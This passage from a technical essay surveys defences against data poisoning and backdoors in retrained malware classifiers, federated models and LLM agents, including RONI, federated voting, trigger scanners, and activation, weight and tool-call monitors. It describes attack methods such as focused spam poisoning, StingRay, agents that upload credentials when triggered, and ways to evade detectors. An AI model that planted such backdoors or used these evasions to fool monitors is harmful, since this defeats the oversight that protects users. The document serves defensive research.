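The remedy for cumulative loss is to compare each candidate with an early version as well as with the incumbent, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. The early version must predate the attack. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) measures an attack by how early the poisoning began and how long it lasted, not by the number of poisoned examples. A model trained a year ago is safe from any attack that began since, however many files the attacker submits, but not from an older one.

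A fixed baseline works less well as the world changes. Suppose the early model scored 95% when it was new but scores 85% on this year's files. A poisoned candidate that scores 93% beats it by eight points, even if a clean candidate would have scored 95%, so the comparison no longer limits the damage.

The vendor could instead keep the old test files and require every candidate to do as well on them as the early model did. But this test may reject good candidates, because a model trained on current malware may reasonably do worse on families that have disappeared. The vendor would then have to keep training on old files just to pass the test.

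In Nelson's network data, real traffic recorded over about six months shifted so much that the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next, even without poison. A strict fixed limit on such a system would cause frequent false alarms.

Training on a longer history involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a simple detector treats any point within a distance R of the average of its training data as normal. If it averages all the points it has ever accepted, the nth point moves the average by at most R/n. An attacker who supplies every new point after the first n₀ clean ones must bring the total to about n₀·e^(d/R) points to move the average a distance d. With 10,000 clean points, moving the average by 5R takes a total of nearly 1.5 million points. If the detector instead gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/10,000, so that older points gradually lose influence, the attacker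 needs only 50,000 points. But the first detector is just as slow to follow legitimate changes in the data.

A practical compromise is to replace the baseline occasionally, after a more careful review than a weekly candidate gets. Without that review, the vendor could choose a poisoned version as the new baseline and make its losses permanent. If the vendor replaces the baseline every 26 weeks and allows three points of loss each time, a family's detection rate can fall by about six points a year. With only the weekly comparison, the attacker in the example lowered the rate by 45 points in 18 weeks.

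### Poison in the held-out set

The argument so far has assumed that the test labels are right, as researchers usually do. In Cinà and colleagues' notation, the training set may contain poisoned samples but the validation set is clean. A vendor that takes both sets from the same feed can't be sure that its validation set is clean.

Suppose the vendor collects 200,000 files in a week and holds out a random 10,000. The attacker has got 1,000 of their malware files into the feed with the label "benign". About 950 of these enter the training set and 50 enter the held-out set. The test marks a candidate that has learned to call this malware benign as correct on all 50, while it marks a clean candidate that recognises the malware as wrong on all 50. The poisoned candidate therefore scores half a percentage point higher, although it is the worse model.

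If a share ε of the held-out files carry the attacker's label, a poisoned model can score up to ε higher than a clean one. This can also stop a vendor from replacing a poisoned incumbent, because a clean model may fail the comparison for labeling those files correctly.

A smaller number of poisoned files has little effect on the score. If the attacker gets 100 files into the feed, about five reach the held-out set and change the score by 0.05 points. But those five files are the ones most relevant to the attack, and the test marks the model correct when it calls them harmless. Tests on individual malware families may not help either, because the vendor would have filed the mislabelled malware with its harmless software.

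Poisoned files can also carry correct labels. In the attack Severi and colleagues studied, the attacker adds the trigger to harmless files, and antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. Clean and poisoned models will both usually classify these files correctly, so including them in the held-out set does not expose the backdoor. To expose it, the vendor would need to test the model on malicious files with the same trigger.

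If the test set is collected independently, so that the attacker has not influenced its files or labels, wrong answers count as errors again and a poisoned model no longer scores higher by agreeing with the attacker. The training and test data have to come from sources that are actually separate. Two commercial feeds may both take their files and verdicts from the same public scanning service, and splitting one feed by date does not help if the attacker submitted files throughout.

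Independent labels are expensive because analysts would need nearly 1,700 hours to label 10,000 files at ten minutes each. The vendor could start by checking the labels on a random sample of its existing held-out set. If 50 of the 10,000 files were mislabelled, a sample of about 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, although the check would also find accidental labelling mistakes.

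Even a perfectly labelled independent set of 10,000 files would probably contain no files from a rare affected region, and it can't include malware that the attacker has not yet released. Files gathered by analysts may also resemble customer traffic less than files from the feed do, so the score could be a less accurate estimate of ordinary performance.

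## Acceptance tests designed to catch poisoned contributions

The gates described so far test a finished candidate model. A vendor can also test new training data before using it, by measuring how each file affects a model and discarding the harmful ones. Federated operators never see the training data, but they can ask their clients to check the combined model. Both methods have caught poisoning in experiments, but their success depends heavily on the test inputs.

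### Reject On Negative Impact

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed a test called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). They studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns from spam and legitimate email, and assumed that an organisation retrains it regularly on everyone's mail. Their attacker can send emails but can't choose their labels, so the organisation correctly labels the attack emails as spam and trains on them.

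RONI tests each new message as follows:

1. Draw 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more of the 50 validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this five times with fresh draws and average the results.
5. Reject the new message if the average harm is large.

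One new message can visibly change the filter when the training set contains only 20 others, but in a set of 10,000 its effect would usually be too small to measure.

The researchers tested RONI against a dictionary attack, in which each email contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. When the filter is trained on these emails as spam, it learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail. When these emails made up 1% of the training set, one version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

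RONI caught all 105 dictionary attack emails and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in a validation set, while an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. Any threshold between those figures separates the two groups. The experiment was small and preliminary, and a threshold that fits these messages might do worse on others.

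RONI failed against a second attack, which Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack. For example, a company that wants to stop the victim from receiving a competitor's bid could send spam containing words likely to appear in it, such as the competitor's name and products. An attacker who added 300 such emails to a mailbox of 5,000 and guessed only 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the target emails. RONI couldn't distinguish these attack emails from ordinary spam.

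The way SpamBayes scores words helps to explain the failure. Let s be the share of spam training messages that contain a certain word, and h the share of legitimate ones that do. The word's raw score runs from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (spam):

score = s / (s + h)

In a mailbox with 2,500 legitimate and 2,500 spam messages, a competitor's name that appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam has a spam score of 0. Adding 100 attack emails that contain the name raises its score to 0.91. The score of a common word that appears in 1,000 legitimate and 500 spam messages, but not in the attack emails, falls only from 0.333 to 0.325, so the filter treats most mail as it did before.

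Nelson and colleagues explain that a dictionary attack affects email broadly, including the messages RONI tests on, while a focused attack affects one future email that isn't among those messages. Their experiments were an early demonstration of a general weakness of held-out tests against targeted poisoning.

RONI would also take an anti-malware vendor a lot of computation. With 200,000 new files a week and five trials per file, the vendor would need at least a million small training runs before each candidate model.

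### Target-aware RONI and StingRay

One remedy is to measure each example's effect on the target itself. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) adapts RONI to do this. The target-aware version starts from an input the model is known to get wrong and searches for the training examples responsible. The defender trains several small models that classify the target correctly, then adds a suspect example to each model's training set and retrains. If too many of the retrained models get the target wrong, the defender discards the example. The defender then repeats the search with stricter thresholds to find examples with subtler effects.

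They tested both versions of RONI against their own single-target poisoning attack, StingRay. In the Android malware experiments, the poison consists of correctly labelled, harmless apps that each share a few features with the malware the attacker wants to protect. The attacker leaves out any app whose individual effect is too large. Together, the remaining apps teach the classifier to associate those features with harmless apps.

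Such poison can pass a test that examines one item at a time. Suppose a classifier flags files that score above zero, and the target malware scores 1.0. If each poisoned app lowers that score by 0.02, one app leaves the target at 0.98, still flagged, but 51 apps bring it below zero. Small training sets magnify each app's effect, which helps target-aware RONI, but the attacker can respond with more apps that have smaller effects.

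In the Android experiments, half of the attacks succeeded. They used 77 poisoned apps on average, about 0.1% of the training set, and the classifier kept 99% of its normal performance. The table gives the results for all four tasks that Suciu and colleagues studied, with an attacker who knew everything about the model.

| Task | Attacks that succeeded | Corrected by RONI | Corrected by target-aware RONI | Performance after target-aware RONI, relative to a clean model |
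| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting Android malware | 50% | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| Predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit | 6% | 0% | 40% | 67% |
| Predicting data breaches at companies | 34% | Ran out of time | 20% | 96% |
| Classifying small photographs | 70% | Too costly to run | Too costly to run | – |

Testing the known target clearly helps, but it left most of the successful attacks uncorrected. The malware figures for the two defences cover only 97 successful attacks, because RONI did not finish in time on the rest. On the software-flaw task, target-aware RONI corrected the most attacks but reduced the model's performance by a third, so a vendor might reasonably refuse to use it.

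These results assume an unusually well-informed attacker. When the attacker knew only 60% of the malware classifier's features, the success rate fell from 50% to about 12%. Keeping some features secret may therefore be a better defence than either version of RONI, at least against this attack.

Because poisoned files work together, it makes sense to test files in groups. A vendor could train one model with a week's files from one feed and another without them, then compare how the two models classify a list of important targets. This takes far fewer training runs than testing every file separately. It could expose poisoned files that do no harm individually, provided that the target is on the list and the attacker hasn't spread the files over many feeds. The vendor would have to repeat the comparison a few times, since churn alone can change how a model classifies a single target.

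In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) argue that a general defence shouldn't rely on identifying poisoned examples, because effective ones can closely resemble clean data. They limited how much any one example could change the model during training and added random noise to the changes. This stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example, and attacks that used several needed more of them to succeed.

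### Listing the inputs an attacker would want changed

Target-aware RONI requires knowing the victim, which the vendor usually doesn't know before promotion. But the vendor can guess which inputs attackers would most want to target and test every candidate model on them directly, without extra training.

An anti-malware vendor's list might include families used in recent ransomware attacks, malware that got past earlier versions of the classifier, and harmless system files whose blocking would cause serious damage. An organisation expecting bids could write mock bids and check that its spam filter delivers them. The mock bids don't have to match the real ones exactly, because a focused attack raises the spam score of any message that uses the same names.

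In the running example, suppose analysts choose 200 malware families, collect 50 correctly labelled files from each, and reject any candidate that misses more than ten files from any one family. Clean candidates that catch 95% of every family would fail this test about once in three years of weekly retraining. A poisoned candidate that missed half of a listed family would almost certainly fail, and one that missed a quarter would fail 74% of the time. These figures assume that each file is missed independently, but files from one family are often missed together, so false alarms would be more common in practice.

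The test uses a targeted list of 10,000 files, as many as the held-out set. The held-out set would probably contain none from a family as rare as the attacker's, while the targeted list includes 50 if the analysts guessed correctly.

If the analysts chose the wrong families, the test gives no information about the attack. The vendor has also spent nearly 1,700 hours labelling files and may trust the candidate model too much. A list of 200 families would cover only 3% of the families in EMBER2024, though analysts should do better than chance at choosing the ones that matter.

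If the list includes the targeted family in 30% of attacks, the test can catch at most 30% of them, however many files it has from each family. Covering more families with fewer files from each may therefore be better. With the same 10,000 files, the vendor could test 20 from each of 500 families and reject any candidate that misses more than six from any one family. The test would still have a 94% chance of catching a candidate that misses half of a listed family, with a false alarm about once a year under the same assumptions.

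The list can't include malware that nobody has seen yet, and it provides little protection against backdoors unless the analysts also guess the trigger. Like the regression suite, it works best if the vendor keeps it secret, since an attacker who knows what is on it can choose another family.

### Acceptance votes by federated clients

Federated operators can't use RONI because they don't hold the training examples. Some also use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined result, not each client's update. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) proposed having clients vote on the combined model, using private data that the attacker can't see.

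In each round, the server sends the new model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with a series of recently accepted models. Each client runs them all on its own labelled data. For every class, the client calculates how often each model misses members of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other inputs to it. The client compares the latest change in these error rates with the changes between earlier accepted models. If the latest change is an outlier, the client votes to reject the new model, and the server discards the model if enough clients vote this way.

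Andreina and colleagues simulated 100 clients classifying small photographs and 3,550 clients classifying handwritten digits. In the first task, the attacker made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. With 20 earlier changes for comparison and five votes required for rejection, the server and clients together caught every attack and rejected at most 4.3% of clean models. When the server checked photograph models without the clients, it rejected 11% to 19% of the clean ones.

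None of the validating clients had pictures of cars against striped backgrounds, so they must have based their votes on the attack's side effects on ordinary pictures, which correspond to q in the p + q bound. The attack replaced the whole model in a single round, and a more gradual attack might have smaller side effects. In the handwriting task, the attacker changed the label of an entire class, so those results provide little evidence about rare targets.

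The method's performance also depended on how many earlier changes it used for comparison. With ten instead of 20, it missed every attack on the handwriting model. With 30, clients voting without the server missed 20% to 60% of the attacks on the photograph model, depending on how the researchers divided the data.

### Dishonest voters and later criticism

BaFFLe assumes that most of the chosen clients are honest, but an honest client with unsuitable data can still vote wrongly. Andreina and colleagues estimate that ten validating clients can include up to three malicious ones. Suppose there are three, and 40% of the seven honest clients fail to notice the poison. About four honest clients then vote to reject a poisoned model, while the malicious clients can cast only three votes against a clean one. Requiring four votes for rejection would therefore block the poisoned model and accept the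 clean one, as long as honest clients rarely reject clean models.

Because the server chooses the ten clients at random, it will sometimes choose more attackers. At least four of the ten will be malicious in about 1% of rounds if 10% of all clients are malicious, and in 12% of rounds if 20% are. In those rounds, the attackers can block a clean model by themselves.

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) later found BaFFLe less effective. In *CrowdGuard*, they tested it against an attacker who kept malicious updates close to normal ones, and the backdoor still worked on 80% of the attacker's inputs. They were promoting a competing method and used a less fully trained model, so their results don't directly contradict the original ones. They also object that BaFFLe needs an initial period without attacks and examines only the model's final answers, which attackers try hardest to keep normal.

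CrowdGuard's clients examine the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and answer) of each contributor's model and vote on each model separately. In nearly all experiments, this method identified every clean and poisoned model correctly. The clients' machines need secure hardware, however, because a client that could freely inspect another's model might extract private information from it.

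Voting on the combined model also lets attackers halt training. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that if poison enters every round, every combined model may fail the vote. In their method, clients test blends of similar updates, and the server keeps the updates used in the better half of the blends.

They also found that accuracy was a poor measure for these tests. The server accepted 26% of the malicious blends when clients compared accuracy for each class, but none when they compared loss, which also reflects how confident the model is. A model can become less sure of an answer before it gets that answer wrong. An anti-malware vendor could likewise compare the candidate's scores, as well as its verdicts, on the vendor's list of important families.

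### Newer methods

*FIDELIS* (2025) has clients vote on every update and accepts those that receive more than half the votes. This assumes that malicious clients are in the minority, but even then a majority vote can fail when honest clients make mistakes. In an example from Rieger and colleagues, 49% of clients are malicious, and one mistake by an honest client may be enough to admit a poisoned model. CrowdGuard reduces this risk by grouping similar voting patterns and discarding the smaller group before counting votes.

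*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes a method in which the server compares new updates with a history of accepted ones, without using client votes or trusted data. The method assumes that the attacker can't see this history or the server's thresholds. It also requires access to individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide. If the server builds the history as it goes along, any poisoned updates it accepts early could become part of its standard for normal updates.

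*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) covers systems with no central server, where each participant exchanges models directly with its neighbours. In its method, ARGUS, a participant that receives an update tries to reconstruct a trigger that would make the model give a particular answer. This alone causes many false alarms, because a neighbour whose data come mostly from one class can produce an update that seems to contain a backdoor for that class. The participant therefore asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. Their reconstructed triggers tend to match if the update contains a real backdoor, but otherwise they look random and differ from one another.

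In the main experiments, which used triggers that filled a small patch of an image, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from over 70% to below 7%. Accuracy stayed within five percentage points of an ideal defence that already knew which participants were malicious. ARGUS requires each participant to have enough honest neighbours to confirm a suspicion. Single-target and subpopulation poisoning add no trigger patch, so the neighbours would have no common trigger to find.

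## Searching the candidate model for hidden behaviour

A vendor can search its candidate model before promotion, much as ARGUS's participants search their neighbours' models. The vendor can sample the model's outputs under unusual settings, work backwards to a possible trigger, compare the model's internal calculations with those of a clean model, or measure how training changed its weights.

Like ARGUS, most of these methods look for backdoors and help little against poisoning that doesn't use a trigger. The recent ones are mainly for language models.

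### Outputs under unusual sampling

A language model picks each token at random from a weighted list of possible tokens. Its temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely ones, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Pallakonda and colleagues found that at high temperatures their SilentCall agents sometimes uploaded the user's credentials even without the trigger date. They gave each poisoned agent 1,000 ordinary requests and repeated the test ten times at each of the higher temperatures. The ranges below cover three ways of training the poisoned agents.

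| Temperature | Malicious calls, 4 billion parameters | Malicious calls, 8 billion parameters | Clean reference models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00% to 0.30% | 0.30% to 0.60% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.98% to 2.04% | 1.94% to 2.54% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.06% to 2.96% | 3.78% to 4.12% | 0% |

At the lowest rate in the bottom row, 144 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one malicious call. The clean reference models made none in 12,000 trials. Anyone who has the weights can therefore run the test with few samples, as long as they can recognise a malicious call.

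Pallakonda and colleagues could do so because they had chosen the upload command themselves and searched for that exact text. A tester who doesn't know the attacker's aim would need a general detector of dangerous commands, and they have not tried one for this purpose. High temperatures also produce odd but harmless commands, which such a detector might flag. The vendor in the running example can't use this test, because its malware classifier always gives the same answer for the same file and has no temperature to raise.

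They also ran four standard benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias and excessive refusal to check whether the poison had damaged the agents' general alignment. On TruthfulQA, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of its clean reference, and on XSTest the poisoned models did better than the references. The only sizeable gap was an eight-point loss on BBQ at one model size, which could be chance. These benchmarks average over ordinary prompts, so the p + q bound applies to them as it does to a held-out set.

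### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, was an early method for reconstructing triggers in image classifiers. For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest change to the images that makes the model give that answer for all of them. A backdoor acts as a shortcut, so the attacker's answer needs a much smaller change than the others.

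Later methods search for a trigger t that minimises a loss such as the following, where x is a clean input and the average runs over many of them:

loss(t) = average of −log P(attacker's answer | x with t added)

The loss is close to zero if adding t almost always produces the attacker's answer. The tester needs some clean inputs, a list of answers an attacker might want, and the model's weights to calculate which changes to t would lower the loss.

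For a malware classifier, the vendor has only one answer to test, because the attacker wants "benign". But the classifier has only two possible answers, so the vendor has no group of other answers to compare the result with and could compare it with results from earlier models instead. If every past version called most malware benign only after at least twelve features were changed, and this week's candidate does so after only three, the vendor has good reason to investigate.

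The largest organised effort to test such methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019 and extended in 2022. NIST hosted a public leaderboard for the detectors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, though it takes a lot of computing. Detectors that examined only the weights were faster and did best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, but became much less effective on large ones.

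The programme also found that clean models can contain "natural trojans", shortcuts learned from ordinary data. An image classifier may associate cows with grass, and a malware classifier may learn that a certain software publisher's name almost always means a harmless file. Trigger reconstruction would find that name whether or not an attacker had planted it. The vendor should probably fix the shortcut in either case, since malware authors can exploit it, but finding it does not prove that anyone poisoned the data.

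Reese and colleagues report that detectors built for one kind of model often failed on another, and that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty. They call large language models an unsolved problem, partly because there are so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Less than two weeks after the date of that report, Microsoft researchers published a way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that language models memorise some of their training data, and that poisoned models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It works as follows:

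1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. It often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the fragments of text that recur in them.
3. Place each fragment before ordinary prompts and score how far it changes the model's behaviour in the ways a trigger does.

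The score combines three signs of a trigger. The first is a pattern in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. A trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. Second, the output becomes more predictable, and third, it differs greatly from the output without the fragment.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. One of the test triggers was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which the models process as five tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, just one of those tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed three or more tokens.

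Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model write one fixed sentence, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It recovered triggers less reliably from models trained to write insecure code, succeeding on most but not all of six, according to Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This is probably because insecure code can take many forms and still depends on what the user asked for, so the attention pattern and the predictability of the output both change less.

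A vendor that trained the candidate itself could probably skip the first step and score recurring fragments from its newest training files directly, instead of relying on the model to reproduce them. This would also cover poison that the model learned from but didn't memorise word for word, although a large training set contains far more fragments than 510 outputs do.

### When the model does not reproduce the poison

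In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested how far the scanner's first step depends on memorised poison. They trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, then let it write freely 512 times. Only one output related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the behaviour.

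The test was only a partial trial of Microsoft's scanner, because it used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each output after 30 tokens. The trigger was also a theme that users can express in many different ways, so the model had no fixed phrase to memorise. Still, the test suggests that a scan may find nothing only because the model did not reproduce its poisoned examples.

Two other projects try to find triggers that depend on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knows the bad behaviour but not what triggers it. They searched for internal changes that produce the behaviour and then interpreted those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. A tester using this method would have to train the suspect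 model further and then test each trigger it states.

### Comparing internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute while processing an input. Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model's activations with those of a clean model, called the anchor. They first train the anchor to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost never include the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

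They then give both models a wider set of prompts. For each prompt x, they add up the distances between the two models' activations h over all layers:

score(x) = Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

A high score means the suspect does something on this prompt that the anchor could not learn from ordinary prompts. The tester needs the suspect's weights, a clean anchor and a broad collection of prompts, but no examples of the bad behaviour.

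The researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts on every model. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the behaviour. In all eight backdoored models, the groups related to the backdoor ranked higher than expected by chance. One of these models changed its political slant only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked about policy, but policy questions and claims of an official role each scored highly on their own. This is encouraging because testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible.

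The method has several weaknesses:

- It can't point towards a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. For two models with such triggers, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with serious crimes. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but did not reveal the trigger.
- The researchers wrote a few of the prompt groups to lie close to the triggers, so a general collection of prompts might do worse.
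- The result is a ranking for a person to interpret. Even a clean model has 26 groups in its top 5%, and the researchers report no false-alarm rate for clean models.
- A poorly matched anchor weakens the signal. With an anchor from a different model family, the ten highest-ranked groups for one backdoor included none that were related to it.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They correctly conclude that evasion damages the backdoor, but in one setting the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place. A malware author might be satisfied with a backdoor that works on about half of their files.

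A vendor that fine-tunes the same model each week can use the deployed version as a baseline for the candidate, but this comparison, like a shadow run, can't reveal a backdoor that both versions share.

Activations are also useful after an incident. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a fixed trigger. The researchers broke the activations into simpler features, some of which separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But removing a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour, so recognising a backdoor does not guarantee being able to switch it off. The method also needs examples of triggered prompts, which a vendor would normally have only after an attack.

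### Weight changes and the retrainer's advantage

Someone who downloads a stranger's model often has only the finished weights. The vendor in the running example also has the incumbent, the training data and the training recipe. It can subtract one version's weights from another's and train reference models to learn how much ordinary retraining changes the weights.

The subtraction is only informative if both versions started from the same weights. Two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. A vendor that retrains from scratch would therefore have to reuse the same starting weights or compare the models' behaviour.

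Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved SilentCall's weights from those of the original model. For each of the model's tables of weights, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and they reported the highest value. For the smaller model, this was 0.0067 with poison and 0.0030 for the clean reference. For the larger model, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280. The poisoned models had moved further even when the researchers compared versions trained for the same number of steps.

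No single threshold would work for both sizes, because the clean larger model moved four times as far as the poisoned smaller one. The researchers had one reference model at each size, so they also couldn't tell how much the result varies between clean training runs.

More reference models would solve that second problem. Suppose the vendor trains n of them and ranks them together with the candidate by how far their weights moved. If the candidate is clean and the vendor trained all n + 1 models in the same way on similar data, each is equally likely to rank first, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). With 19 reference models, that chance is 5%, or two to three false alarms a year, but the vendor has to do 19 extra training runs a week.

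Clean data for the references is harder to find. Pallakonda and colleagues had a clean copy of every poisoned conversation, but the vendor doesn't know which of this week's 200,000 files are poisoned. If it trains the references on older files that it trusts, the candidate may rank first only because it learned about new malware. Leaving out one feed at a time would make the comparison fairer, unless the attacker has submitted files to every feed.

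### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to identify part of the trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar reasons that if a model has learned to react to a certain token, the weights that process that token must have changed. For each token k, Khilar multiplies ΔW, the difference between the suspect model's weights and a clean reference model's, by x_k, the token's usual representation when it enters a layer. The size of the result, s(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖, measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.

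These sizes are not useful on their own, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own history in a handful of clean models:

z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k

Suppose one token scores 30 in the candidate model and averages 29 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 2. Another scores 12 and averages 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The second token is much more suspicious despite its lower raw score, because its z-score is 8 and the first token's is only 0.5.

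The test backdoor made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested if the prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". In all 14 models that Khilar counts in the main result, the highest-ranked word or word fragment was part of the trigger phrase. They covered six trigger phrases and two model designs, both with fewer than half a billion parameters.

The highest z in a model can also serve as an alarm. Khilar found that this alarm flagged two of six clean models, both of which had used a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). After Khilar rescaled every model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models, the alarm flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoor. A vendor that always uses the same training recipe would avoid these false alarms, but it should repeat the calibration if the recipe changes.

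Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method completely. In one, the attacker leaves the early layers untrained, fills them with random changes of a normal size and puts the backdoor in later layers. In the other, the attacker adds Khilar's formula to the training objective as a penalty. The backdoor still worked every time, and the method no longer ranked any part of the trigger first.

Both attacks require control of the training process. That is a problem for someone who downloads a model, but an outsider who can only submit files to the vendor's feeds can't freeze layers or change the training objective. A vendor that retrains its own model therefore faces an attacker with fewer means of hiding, and it also has better comparisons.

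No one has yet tried the method on large models or malware classifiers. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score for ranking poisoned models above clean ones fell from a perfect 1.0 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5. For a malware classifier, the vendor could replace tokens with file features and use its past weekly updates as the clean comparison. But if an earlier update contained the same poison, the trigger would look normal.

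Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that combines evidence from weights, activations, outputs and possible triggers. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A promotion gate that rejected suspicious models would therefore have blocked all 22 models, and one that accepted them would have let through one of the five backdoored models.

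### Monitoring what the model does

A vendor can also check each action when the model attempts it. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor for tool calls that needs no access to the model. A small classifier screens every call, then a language model reads the conversation around the calls that look most dangerous and judges whether the user's request justifies them. Pallakonda and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,007 calls.

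| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls wrongly flagged | Average delay per call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 milliseconds |
| With a judge of 0.8 billion parameters | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 milliseconds |
| With a judge of 2 billion parameters | 100% | 1.73% | 520 milliseconds |
| With OpenAI's GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 milliseconds |

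The recommended version runs on the operator's own machines and has a false alarm rate of 1.73%. An agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would trigger about 17 false alarms. The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that it would catch other attacks, because every malicious call in the test was the same upload command. An attacker could choose a command that looks more like routine work.

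Before promotion, the vendor can run this monitor on the tool calls the candidate proposes in a shadow run, without executing any of them. Matsuoka points out that a trigger may depend on the tools or permissions an agent has, so testing the model in a chat window can't show how it will behave as an agent. A shadow run uses the real setting, but the trigger may first appear after the run ends, so it is worth keeping the monitor on after promotion.

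Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, argue that runtime checks are especially useful for models that change often, because a full audit after every update is expensive. Their method uses a common technique for speeding up language models, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. If a backdoor activates in the main model, a clean draft model keeps proposing normal tokens, and the main model usually rejects more of them.

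They prove a lower limit on how far the acceptance rate must fall. Let D be the distance between the main model's normal and triggered behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let m be the distance between the draft model and the main model's normal behaviour. Then:

fall in acceptance rate ≥ D − 2m

If D is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the rate must fall by at least 0.5, for example from 80% to 30%. If m is 0.5, the formula guarantees nothing, so the draft model has to imitate the main one closely. It also has to stay clean, so the vendor should not retrain it on the same new data. An agent that adds one malicious call to a long, otherwise normal reply might barely change the average.

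### Why published detection rates may not transfer

Most tests of detectors use backdoors that researchers planted with standard settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensively the backdoored model trained on the poison. They tested two detectors that reconstruct triggers and one that learns to recognise backdoored models from summary statistics of their weights. On an existing set of TrojAI models, the three caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoors and cleared between 83% and 100% of the clean models.

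The researchers then trained their own backdoored text classifiers in three ways. Moderate training used typical settings. Conservative training used less poison and smaller steps, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. Aggressive training used larger steps and continued for 200 passes through the data. Conservative and aggressive training both made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, the weight-based detector's success fell from 100% to zero.

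Conservative and aggressive training defeat trigger reconstruction for different reasons. After conservative training, the search can still reach the true trigger, but the loss there is about 5.0 instead of 0.6, so the detector doesn't flag it as a trigger. After aggressive training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, so nearby guesses provide no signal to guide the search towards it.

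An outsider can decide how many poisoned files to submit, but can't choose the vendor's step size or number of training passes. Most detection experiments use far more poisoned data than an outsider is likely to get into a large training set.

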